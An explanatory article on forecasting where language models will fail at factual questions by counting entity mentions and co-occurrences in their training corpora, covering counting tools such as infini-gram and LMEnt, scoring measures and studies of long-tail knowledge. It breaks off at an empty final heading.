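# Predicting where a language model will fail from statistics of its training data

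## What does it mean to forecast a model's failures from its training data?

A language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. It learns facts unevenly, because the documents mention a few things millions of times and most things hardly at all. Forecasting a model's failures from its training data means counting those mentions and using the counts to estimate, before anyone relies on the model, which questions it will get wrong.

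*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of the subject, uses the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" as an example. The setting is closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from what it has learned, without documents or a search engine. Without asking the model the question, an observer who can search the training text could count the documents that name Dante and those that name both Dante and Florence, the correct answer. The observer could also check how often the same model was right about other people with similar counts. This evidence helps estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly, much as a driver's age and yearly mileage help estimate the chance of an accident, but it doesn't determine what the model will write.

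### The training text and its long tail

Developers build a model in stages. In the longest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text called the pretraining corpus. A token is a word or a fragment of one. For example, the RedPajama models split "Manifesto" into "Man", "if" and "esto" (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents.

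In post-training, the last stage, developers show the model example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and then reward it for answers that a program can check. A count from the pretraining corpus misses whatever midtraining and post-training change. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counted word pairs in the OLMo 2 models' midtraining text as well as their pretraining text, but post-training is harder to account for. It can push a model to hedge or abstain (decline to answer) on obscure questions, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), so the user may never see a fact that the model learned.

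The things worth counting are mostly entities, meaning people, places, organisations, works and anything else that has a name. An entity can have several names and can share a name with other entities. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that calls an American football team "Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", but also uses "Buffalo" for the city. Entity frequency is the number of times a corpus mentions an entity, under one or all of its names. A co-occurrence count is the number of documents or passages that mention both of two given entities, such as Dante and Florence.

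These counts are extremely lopsided. Badhe and colleagues describe the spread of information in web text as roughly Zipfian, meaning that if items are ranked from most to least mentioned, an item's count is inversely proportional to its rank. Suppose a corpus mentions one million entities, and the most popular one appears a million times. Under this rule, the second entity has 500,000 mentions, the thousandth has 1,000, the hundred-thousandth has 10 and the last has one. The top thousand entities, 0.1% of the total, account for 52% of all mentions. The 900,000 entities with fewer than ten mentions each together account for 16%. The average entity has about 14 mentions, but the median entity has two. The many rarely mentioned entities and facts are called the long tail.

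### Three moments of prediction

A forecast can come before training, while the developer has only a corpus and a planned model size. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of forecast in *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks*. They trained three models on 1.5 trillion tokens, at a cost of $560,000, and related each fact's counts in the training data and the model's size to the accuracy they measured. They wanted to forecast gaps because a failed training run is expensive, and a developer who foresees a gap can add text to fill it. The inputs to their equation exist before training, but they had to fit the equation to answers from finished models.

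Once a model exists, a forecaster can do better than that by testing it on a few thousand questions and plotting accuracy against the counts. The forecaster can then estimate accuracy on any new topic from its count alone, without asking the model about it. This is the kind of forecast that matters for deciding in advance where to use a model.

The last chance to predict a failure comes after the model has written an answer but before anyone acts on it. At this stage, Zhang and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They counted how often the wording of the question and of the answer appears in the corpus, and combined those counts with the probability that the model gave to its words.

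Some methods make their prediction between these moments and need no corpus. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) applied a simple formula to a model's internal activity after it had read a question, but before it produced any tokens, to predict whether its answer would be correct. Such a probe is an alternative to counting and a useful benchmark for it, but it requires running the model on the question.

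The counts a forecaster can use also depend on when the forecast is made. If a model is asked where Dante was born, researchers can count the documents that name both Dante and Florence before it responds, because their test questions come with answers. A company that wants to screen its users' questions doesn't have the answers, so it can only count the documents that name Dante. After the model has answered "Ravenna", a forecaster can count the documents that name both Dante and Ravenna, but that count is probably high too, because Dante died there.

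### Groups, single questions and averages

A forecast can be group-level, predicting average accuracy over many questions with similar numbers of relevant training documents, or item-level, predicting whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. Kandpal and colleagues worked with groups. They sorted questions into bins by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), averaged the accuracy in each bin, and left bins with fewer than 500 questions out of their plots. For BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 25% at around ten relevant documents to above 55% at around ten thousand.

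A forecast of a model's accuracy on a group of questions is informative about the group but much less so about any single question. If the model gets 25% of a group right, betting on "wrong" every time wins three bets in four, but if it gets 55% right, the best bet wins only 55% of the time. An almost perfect group-level forecast can therefore leave most individual outcomes uncertain.

Both kinds differ from the better-known scaling laws, which relate a model's size, data and training compute to its overall loss (how badly it predicts the next token) or its average score on a set of tests. Scaling laws can be very accurate. *Introducing Olmicro*, a November 2026 announcement from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that a trend line through four small models predicted the average score of a fifth, larger model to within 0.3 points. But the trend line does not predict which questions the larger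 model will miss.

A newer model can even have a lower average score on a test that matters to someone who cares about obscure facts. Ettinger and colleagues report that the score on a mathematics test rises from 49.2 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 96.2 for its successor of the same size. But the score on PopQA, a set of short questions about entities of widely varying popularity, falls from 37.2 to 30.9.

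### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast, someone must first mark the model's answers. The usual rule is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches one on a list of accepted answers. For the Dante question, the list that Kandpal and colleagues show contains "Florence", "City of Florence" and even "Italy", but "Firenze", the city's Italian name, is marked wrong. Some of the failures reported in this literature are also correct answers that the list leaves out.

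An invented example illustrates the other measures. It has four groups of 100 questions each, with the accuracy for each group shown below. The right-hand column shows the accuracy given by the best-fitting straight line, which rises ten points for every tenfold increase in documents.

| Documents naming both entities | Accuracy | Accuracy on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25% |
| 100 | 20% | 35% |
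| 1,000 | 60% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 55% |

Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Here, with the counts on a logarithmic scale so that each tenfold step has equal length, *r* is 0.71. Spearman's rank correlation, a variant that uses only the order of the values, is 0.6. Kandpal and colleagues used rank correlation to compare corpora. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in two large public collections, the Pile and ROOTS, and found that the rankings were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97.

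R-squared is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. The average accuracy in the table is 40%. Someone who predicts 40% for every group misses by 10, 20, 20 and 10 points, and the squares of those misses add up to 1,000. The line misses by 5, 15, 15 and 5 points, and those squares add up to 500. The line therefore removes half of the squared error, so R-squared is 0.5.

R-squared drops to about 0.05 when the same line is scored on the 400 single questions, each of which is either right (1) or wrong (0). The model and the counts are the same, but averaging within groups had removed most of the variation before scoring. A high R-squared for groups therefore does not imply a high R-squared for individual answers.

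For forecasts about single answers, researchers mostly prefer AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the forecast gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the counts behind three correct answers are 5,000, 800 and 40, and those behind two wrong answers are 300 and 20. The correct answer has the higher count in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For the 400 questions in the table, using their group's count as the score gives an AUROC of 0.63.

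Zhang and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.6 when they used only counts of the question's wording. Probes often do better, but they can do worse on unfamiliar material. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on others. The AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.709 on questions about a given passage. On medical questions it fell from 0.624 to 0.558, not far from the 0.5 that guessing would give.

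### The models that outsiders can check

Counting what appears in a model's training data requires access to the corpus, and few developers publish theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the topics on which the companies disclosed least. Publishing a model's weights (its parameters) is not enough. Anyone can download and run Alibaba's Qwen 3, for instance, but outsiders cannot count what its training text mentions. Here, an open model is one whose weights and pretraining corpus are both public. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from a handful of open model families.

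| Family | Developer | Largest model (parameters) | Public corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 20 billion | The Pile (825 gigabytes) |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 12 billion | The Pile |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | ROOTS (490 gigabytes in English) |
| RedPajama-INCITE | Together AI | 7 billion | RedPajama (1.3 trillion tokens) |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion | Dolma (3 trillion tokens) |
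| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | OLMo-mix-1124, then Dolmino-mix-1124 |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 32 billion | Dolma 3 Mix (about 6 trillion tokens) |

Researchers have chosen among these partly for convenience. Zhang and colleagues picked RedPajama because its corpus is large enough to resemble those of modern models but small enough to search with a university's computers. Gottesman and colleagues trained 12 small models of their own on English Wikipedia alone. They had labelled about 400 million mentions of more than seven million entities in its 3.6 billion tokens. Pythia, from 2023, became a standard choice because EleutherAI released it in a range of sizes, with snapshots from the middle of training. Ai2 presents Olmicro, a set of five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, as a continuation of that approach.

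If a model's training data is secret, the only option is to use a proxy corpus, a public collection whose counts stand in for the missing ones. Kandpal and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-3 with counts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scaled the counts up to the size of GPT-3's training data. They put the results in an appendix because they could not be sure what that data contained, exactly how large the models were, or whether OpenAI had trained them further.

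## How are mentions of a fact counted in trillions of words?

Researchers estimate how often a corpus states a fact, such as Dante's birth in Florence, by counting appearances of the names in it. Counting every document that states the fact, however it is phrased, would be better, but that would require reading the whole corpus again for each new fact. With names, a computer can go through the corpus once, record where every name appears, and use that index for every later question. Some methods identify which entity each name refers to, while others only match the characters.

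### Linking names to entities

An entity linker is a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database such as Wikidata, where every entity has its own identifier. A good linker gives "Florence" one identifier in an article about Tuscany and another in an article about Florence Nightingale.

Kandpal and colleagues ran a linker called DBpedia Spotlight over every document and stored a list of the documents that mention each entity. They then ran it on each test question together with the accepted answers, because the linker was more accurate on the combined text. For the Dante question, this gives Dante Alighieri and Florence. The co-occurrence count is the number of documents on both entities' lists. If Dante's list contains documents 3, 17, 40 and 88, and Florence's contains 3, 40, 52, 88 and 90, the count is three. Each document counts once, however often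 it repeats the names.

When a question mentions several entities, the pipeline uses the one that co-occurs most often with the answer, so the choice requires knowing the answer. The researchers also dropped questions with a count of zero because they thought a zero was probably a linking error. This removes any facts that really are missing from the corpus, which a model is least likely to get right.

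A document can name both entities without containing the fact that links them. To see how often this happens, the researchers took 300 trivia questions, picked one counted document at random for each, and read it. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained only some relevant information, and 40% contained none. One question was which New York building by a certain architect was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. A document that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but leaves out its height would count as having only some relevant information.

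These errors do little harm when a study compares common facts with rare ones. If, for every fact, a third of the counted documents actually state it, every count is three times too high. On a logarithmic scale, that moves all the points by the same distance and leaves the correlation unchanged. The errors matter much more for a single rare fact. If each counted document has a 33% chance of stating the fact, independently of the others, then a fact with a count of three has a 30% chance of appearing in none of them, compared with 2% for a fact with a count of ten.

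### Searching for exact text

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe a search engine that counts exact phrases in corpora of more than a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of all the positions in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. Take the sentence "Florence exiled Dante but Florence later honoured Dante" and number its words from 1 to 8. Sorting the positions gives this table:

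| Row | Position | Text from that position onwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | but Florence later honoured Dante |
| 2 | 8 | Dante |
| 3 | 3 | Dante but Florence later honoured Dante |
| 4 | 2 | exiled Dante but Florence later honoured Dante |
| 5 | 1 | Florence exiled Dante but Florence later honoured Dante |
| 6 | 5 | Florence later honoured Dante |
| 7 | 7 | honoured Dante |
| 8 | 6 | later honoured Dante |

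The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 8, 3, 2, 1, 5, 7, 6. The computer does not need to store the right-hand column, because it can look up the text at each position.

All the occurrences of a phrase are now in neighbouring rows, so the computer only has to find the first and last rows to count them. It does this by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search. To count "Florence", the computer looks at row 4, which begins with "exiled". This comes before "Florence" alphabetically, so the first match must be in rows 5 to 8. Row 6 begins with "Florence", so the computer checks row 5, which also begins with "Florence" and is therefore the first match. A similar search finds that row 6 is the last match, so the count is two. The longer phrase "Florence later" matches only row 6, so its count is one. The computer can also use the positions in the matching rows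 to find the documents.

Since each look halves the list, the number of looks grows very slowly with the size of the corpus. Finding the first match takes three looks in a list of eight rows and about 41 in a list of 1.4 trillion, the number of tokens in RedPajama. Liu and colleagues report that their engine counts a phrase in RedPajama in less than 20 milliseconds on average, even if the phrase is a thousand tokens long. The text and its suffix array take 10 terabytes. A simple table of all the five-token phrases in a corpus of that size, with their counts, would take 28 terabytes and wouldn't include counts for longer phrases.

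Pairs of names are harder to count because any amount of text can separate them. The engine's AND query counts the places where two phrases occur near each other. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint* page, "near" in the free public service means within 100 tokens by default, though users can set a different limit of up to 1,000. Kandpal and colleagues' method would count an article that mentions Dante at the beginning and Florence 2,000 tokens later, but this query would not.

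The public service also estimates some counts. If a phrase in an AND query has more than 50,000 matches, the service checks a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and scales up the result. For example, if five million documents contain "Florence" and 60 of them also mention some minor poet, the service checks one document in a hundred. It has a 55% chance of finding none of the 60 and returning zero. If it finds one, it returns 100. According to the documentation, even the simple query "birds AND oil" can return zero for this reason. Users can raise the threshold to 500,000, and infini-gram's *Python Package*, which runs on the user's own computer, has no fixed limit on either the threshold or the distance. For a rare entity paired with a common one, a forecaster should treat a zero from the public service as missing data.

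A suffix array is larger than the text it indexes, which is a problem for very large collections. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, reduced the index to 44% of the size of the text. Their program compresses the text, stores only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and works out the missing entries during a search. This makes searches slower, and counting a string of 1,000 characters in a 17-terabyte corpus took 25 seconds. They estimate that one machine would need 1,200 days to index all of Common Crawl, the public web archive of about a petabyte that supplies much of the text in training corpora.

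### Counting documents, copies and pronouns

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) took another approach, using a set of tools called WIMBD. Its search tool uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. A search for two names can therefore find documents that contain both, however far apart the names are. WIMBD can also compute statistics over an entire corpus. Running all the researchers' analyses on C4, a web corpus of 365 million documents, took about 47 hours on a machine with 224 processors and cost an estimated $443. That estimate excludes keeping the search index online, which they describe as expensive.

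They also found many duplicate documents, which affect every method of counting. About half of the documents in RedPajama are duplicates, as are more than 60% of those in the Pile, partly because the Pile's creators deliberately repeated some sources. A count of 100 documents may represent one article and 99 copies. If the model was trained on all the copies, its training data did contain the fact 100 times, but always in the same words. If the developer removed duplicates before training, the count is too high.

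String searches miss a mention if the text uses a pronoun or a description instead of a name. Gottesman and colleagues built LMEnt, a labelled version of Wikipedia, to solve this problem. They combined three sources of labels. Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which editors add by hand, identify some mentions with near certainty. An entity linker finds other names. A coreference program then groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so "the team" receives the football team's identifier if it is grouped with "Buffalo Bills".

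The researchers compared this index with string searches for 1,000 entities, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether each passage really mentioned the entity. At least 97% of the passages from LMEnt did. For a search that matched the entity's main name exactly, including capital letters, the figure fell to 84% as the search returned more passages. For a search that ignored capitals and included alternative names, it fell to 27%. Adding alternative names made the string searches worse because some of those names usually refer to something else. The list for the city of Buffalo, for example, includes "City of Light", which usually means Paris.

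It is unclear whether a pronoun should count as much as a name. Among facts that appear in more than 1,000 passages, LMEnt's largest model was more often right when a larger share of those passages named both entities explicitly. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that even an exact count of mentions would not fully measure what the model can learn from them.

The methods also differ greatly in cost:

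| Method | Text processed | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity linking with DBpedia Spotlight | 2.1 terabytes | 128 CPU cores | About 3 weeks |
| infini-gram | 1.4 trillion tokens | 128 CPUs | About 2 days |
| infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | 128 virtual CPUs | 50 days |
| LMEnt | 3.6 billion tokens | 8 H100 GPUs | 5 days |

At LMEnt's rate, the same eight GPUs would need more than five years to label RedPajama and about 22 years to label Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens. A developer with 8,000 GPUs could label Olmo 3's tokens in about eight days, but a university could not. LMEnt also used Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which were its most valuable source of labels, and most web pages have nothing equivalent.

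### How counts go wrong

String searches can overcount. A search for the Italian city of "Florence", for example, also matches a city in South Carolina and a common first name. Requiring "Dante" nearby removes most of the wrong matches, but this filter can't be used when a question names only one entity.

Searches can also miss mentions of a fact. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) used infini-gram, a search engine that matches tokens, to count how often diseases appear near symptoms. A phrase can break into different tokens if it begins with a capital letter or follows a space, so the researchers had to search for about four versions of every term and combine the results. In one of their examples, "myasthenia gravis", a disease that weakens the muscles, appeared near "muscle weakness" 49,850 times and near "drooping eyelid" 347 times. Neither it nor any of the four other diseases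 in the question ever appeared near "diminished motor strength". Those zero counts reflect the wording, since the phrase means much the same as "muscle weakness".

Synonyms can fix such a problem or make it worse. In another question, the correct answer was "hypertensive emergency", which never appeared near "throbbing headache". When the researchers added "pounding headache" and two other synonyms, the correct answer rose from fourth place to first. But adding "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" in a different question only raised the counts for wrong answers. Even without synonyms, a simple formula based on counts from the Dolma corpus chose the right diagnosis for 46.7% of 719 exam questions, using five symptoms that GPT-4o had picked out from each. OLMo Instruct 7B, trained on that corpus, scored 44.1%, and guessing would have scored 20%.

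In a multilingual corpus, a search for "Dante" counts English, Italian and Spanish pages together, because those languages share a script, but it misses Russian and Japanese pages. It isn't clear which of these pages should count, because that depends on whether a model can use what it read in Italian to answer a question in English. Kandpal and colleagues left this question open and counted only the English part of BLOOM's corpus, although the model had also trained on the rest.

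Finally, a count of how often two entities appear together doesn't show how they are related. Dante was born in Florence, and the city later exiled him. "Where was Dante born?" and "Which city exiled Dante?" therefore have the same count, even if the corpus discusses one event far more than the other.

### When only the name changes

A question can refer to the same thing by different names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of name matters. They used Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Their dataset, RedirectQA, pairs each of 14,672 facts with the title of the relevant article and at least one other name, for a total of 30,560 fact-name pairs.

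All 13 models tested switched between right and wrong answers on some questions when only the name changed. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back, it answered "actor". Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one when the question called him "Pepillo II".

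A pilot study with Pythia-12B compared 14,489 pairs of questions that differed only in whether they called an entity by its article title or by another name. In 23.7% of the pairs, the model got one question right and the other wrong. It was right only with the article title in 2,821 pairs and only with the other name in 608. When the model could answer a question that used the article title, it failed 40% of the time with the other name. Counts of the entity alone cannot predict these failures, because the entity is the same in both questions.

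The type of name made a large difference. Models handled small changes in spelling, such as missing accents, best and aliases and abbreviations worst. Initialisms like "NYT" were especially hard. Common mistakes, such as misspellings, generally fell in between. Larger models in the same family were often, but not always, more consistent.

Nishida and colleagues then asked which count goes with correct answers: the frequency of the name in the question, or the frequency of the entity under all its names. The two tend to rise together, so the researchers used partial correlations. To calculate one, they removed the part of both accuracy and entity frequency that a straight line based on name frequency could predict, and correlated what was left. They then did the same with the two frequencies swapped. The results for two of the models were:

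| Model | Name in the question | Entity frequency | Name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Article title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Other name | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Article title | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Other name | 0.065 | 0.114 |

If a question uses an entity's article title, the frequency of that title adds almost nothing to the prediction once the total count for the entity is known. This supports the usual practice of counting entities and testing models with their standard names, and it suggests that models carry over some of what they learn under one name to another. If the question uses a less standard name, both counts help, and for OLMo 2 32B the frequency of the name matters more. Forecasts of failures on real users' questions should therefore use both counts.

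All these correlations are small, partly because they concern single facts rather than group averages. They also leave out the rarest names, because the researchers could include a combination only if their entity linker had found that name for that entity at least once. For the models trained on the Pile, this left 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations.

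## Do models fail more often on facts their training data rarely mention?

Language models fail more often on facts that their training data rarely mention. Researchers have found this in models of many sizes and several designs, and in 12 languages. It is less clear whether the rarity itself causes the failures, and whether they disappear in larger models.

Kandpal and colleagues, who first posted their results in 2022, tested the BLOOM models, which have between 560 million and 176 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo family, which has between 125 million and 20 billion. They showed each model four example questions with answers, asked it a new one and marked the response by exact match. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, BLOOM-176B's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55%, or roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant training documents. The other models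 showed the same upward trend, as did the results on Natural Questions, a set of queries people had typed into Google.

Model size mattered even for the best-known facts. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was right more than four times as often as the smallest BLOOM model. The number of relevant documents therefore predicts accuracy only for a particular model. These models date from 2021 and 2022, and their accuracy figures are outdated, but the upward trend has persisted. Nishida and colleagues found that accuracy rose with entity frequency in all the open models they tested, including OLMo 2 32B.

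### Which mentions matter

Accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mention the question's entity alone, or the answer's alone. But well-known entities tend to appear together with more of everything, so these counts may have correlated with accuracy only because they track the co-occurrence count. Among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents, Kandpal and colleagues found no correlation between either single count and accuracy. So even a million mentions of Dante may not help a model learn a fact about him that the corpus rarely states. This is a problem for a company that screens users' questions, since it can count only the question's entity.

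Gottesman and colleagues confirmed the result with their more exact labels for Wikipedia. They compared five predictors of accuracy: how many passages mention the subject, how many mention the answer, how many mention both, how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and how many view the answer's. The number of passages that mention both predicted accuracy best, including for models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

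Some facts about a thing also appear more often than others. Thousands of texts may name a famous bridge, but few of them mention when it opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on facts of varying obscurity, including the names of bridges, museums and universities and the years they opened. For things that appear in at most five language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right year 26% of the time. For things in 16 or more editions, they gave the right name 73% of the time but the right year only 47% of the time.

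### Are rare facts simply harder?

These correlations don't show that scarcity causes the errors. Questions about obscure things could be harder for some other reason, such as vague wording or mistakes in the answer key. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by measuring how well people did. They took the Natural Questions that five annotators had answered and scored one annotator's answers against those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern.

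This reply only partly answers the objection, because the annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, while the models answered from memory. The researchers suggest that rare topics have shorter articles and simpler questions, which would make the answers easier to find. When they gave GPT-Neo models a paragraph that contained the answer, the models' accuracy fell as the number of relevant documents rose, just as the annotators' accuracy had. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the questions about rare facts are clear and have sound answer keys, but not that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones. People answering from memory would probably also do worse on obscure facts.

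To test causation more directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4. They chose 100 trivia questions from each range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model from scratch on the remaining documents. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because both did badly.

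Both models answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain the gap. The first model may have learned the answers from the deleted documents, but the second model's shorter training could also have contributed. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training affects those questions too. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have been a better control.

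The shorter training probably explains only a small part of the gap. If accuracy rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in documents, as it did for BLOOM-176B, then losing 30% of the documents on every topic should lower accuracy by about 1.5 points. A bigger limitation is that the experiment removed common facts, whereas a developer filling a gap would add documents about rare ones. The deleted documents also contained other information about the same entities, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from removing the sentences that state the fact.

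Experiments like this are expensive because they require training a model twice. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) cited this cost as their reason for drawing no causal conclusions from the counts in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*.

Training a small model on invented facts settles the question with less computation. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) generated biographies of 20,000 imaginary people and mixed them into ordinary web text, making a billion tokens in total. They divided the people into nine groups, whose biographies appeared once, twice, four times and so on, up to 256 times. Names, birthplaces, employers and other details were random, so no group was harder than another. A model with 42.5 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 80% as exposures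 increased from about 10 to 100. Only the number of exposures differed between the groups, so it must have caused the difference in accuracy.

The thresholds don't carry over to other models. When the researchers trained the same design on biographies alone, accuracy appears to have risen fastest at around two to four exposures, compared with about 32 in the web text. Developers can save computing power by rounding the numbers in a model's calculations to four bits instead of 16. A model trained this way on the web text needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same accuracy, although its loss on ordinary text, the usual measure of training progress, was only about 2% higher.

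### Eight models trained on the same text

Another weakness of comparing existing models is that they usually differ in both design and training text. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, avoided this by training eight models on the same five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They used four designs in two sizes each, ranging from 172 million to 432 million parameters. Two of the designs, GPT-2 and Llama, are transformers, like most large language models. The other two, xLSTM and Mamba2, are alternatives to the transformer.

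For each fact, the researchers counted the sentences that mention both of its entities under any of their listed names. They then tested the models with BEAR, a set of multiple-choice questions. To ask for the capital of Uganda, for example, they wrote one sentence for each option, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and took the sentence to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

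| Design | Under 1,024 mentions, smaller model | Under 1,024 mentions, larger model | 1,024 or more, smaller model | 1,024 or more, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 26.2% | 28.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 32.7% | 88.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 26.4% | 29.0% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 26.8% | 30.5% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

All eight models scored 51 to 60 points higher on the common facts than on the less common ones. The larger model of each design beat the smaller one by two to four points on the less common facts, but size made no consistent difference on the common facts.

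Christoph and colleagues also fitted a formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + *x*)^α

Here *x* is the number of mentions, and α measures how much a model gains from additional ones. α ranged from 0.084 for the smaller GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the larger Llama model. For the Llama model, the formula gives a 12% chance with no mentions, 34% with ten, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The chance with no mentions is above zero because a model can guess among the options, learn from related facts, or learn from mentions that the search missed.

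The formula underestimates accuracy on common facts. The larger Llama model got 85% of the facts with at least 1,024 mentions right, but the formula predicts 85% accuracy only at about 2.5 million mentions. This is probably because only about 3% of the test's facts are this common, so they had little influence on the fit. Anyone who forecasts with such a curve should check it separately for common and rare facts.

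Gottesman and colleagues got a different result on model size, using models of 170 million to one billion parameters that were also trained only on Wikipedia. The larger models did better on facts whose entities share at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer facts. The test formats may explain the disagreement. On BEAR, a weak association can be enough for a model to pick the right option, whereas Gottesman's models had to produce the answer themselves. The two studies also drew the line between common and rare in different places, so some facts that Gottesman and colleagues counted as common would fall below 1,024 mentions in the BEAR study.

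Their results also show how much an average score depends on the mix of questions. On PopQA questions about entities that often appear together, their largest model scored 66%, compared with 67% for Pythia-1.4B and 74% for OLMo 2 1B. On all of PopQA, which consists mostly of rare facts, the same three models scored 7.4%, 8.7% and 13.9%. A company that tests a model on well-known facts could therefore badly overestimate how it will do on obscure ones.

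Even these careful counts did not fully predict what a model learned. Gottesman and colleagues compared snapshots of one model taken 20,000 training steps apart. Between snapshots, the model learned some facts that it saw ten times or fewer and forgot some that it saw more than 1,000 times.

### Facts learned through another language

A fact can be rare in one language and common in another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked OLMo-7B about 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents in Dolma, the model's training corpus, that name both of the fact's entities in the language of the question. Across all the languages, the group-level correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

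The researchers also tested snapshots from throughout the model's training. The correlation was weak after about 20 billion and 41 billion tokens, but had reached 0.95 by 125 billion. Accuracy in English was about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely improved during the next 1.5 trillion tokens of the same kind of text.

They then tried to predict single answers with a simple rule for each language, which forecasts a correct answer if the count is above a threshold and a wrong one if it is below. Results for six of the languages were:

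| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Forecasts that were right | Correct answers below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% | 296 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

These figures overstate how well the rule predicts, because Liu and colleagues chose each threshold to give the best score on the same facts. The model also answered about 80% of the English questions correctly, so always forecasting a correct answer would have scored almost as well as the rule's 82%.

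In Arabic, the model correctly answered 209 questions about facts with counts below the threshold (last column), and these account for nearly all the rule's mistakes there. The researchers think the model had learned many of these facts from English text and could use them in other languages. They compared the model's internal activity for each question with its activity for the English version. Among low-count facts, the two were more alike when the model answered correctly than when it didn't.

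Guessing may also explain some of the surprising successes, which were concentrated in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on or which religion a person follows. Transfer between languages was limited, and a large gap between English and most other languages remained throughout training. But a forecast for Arabic questions that ignores English documents will underestimate accuracy on some facts. For languages that share English's alphabet, the counts already include some English pages.

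### How large would a model have to be?

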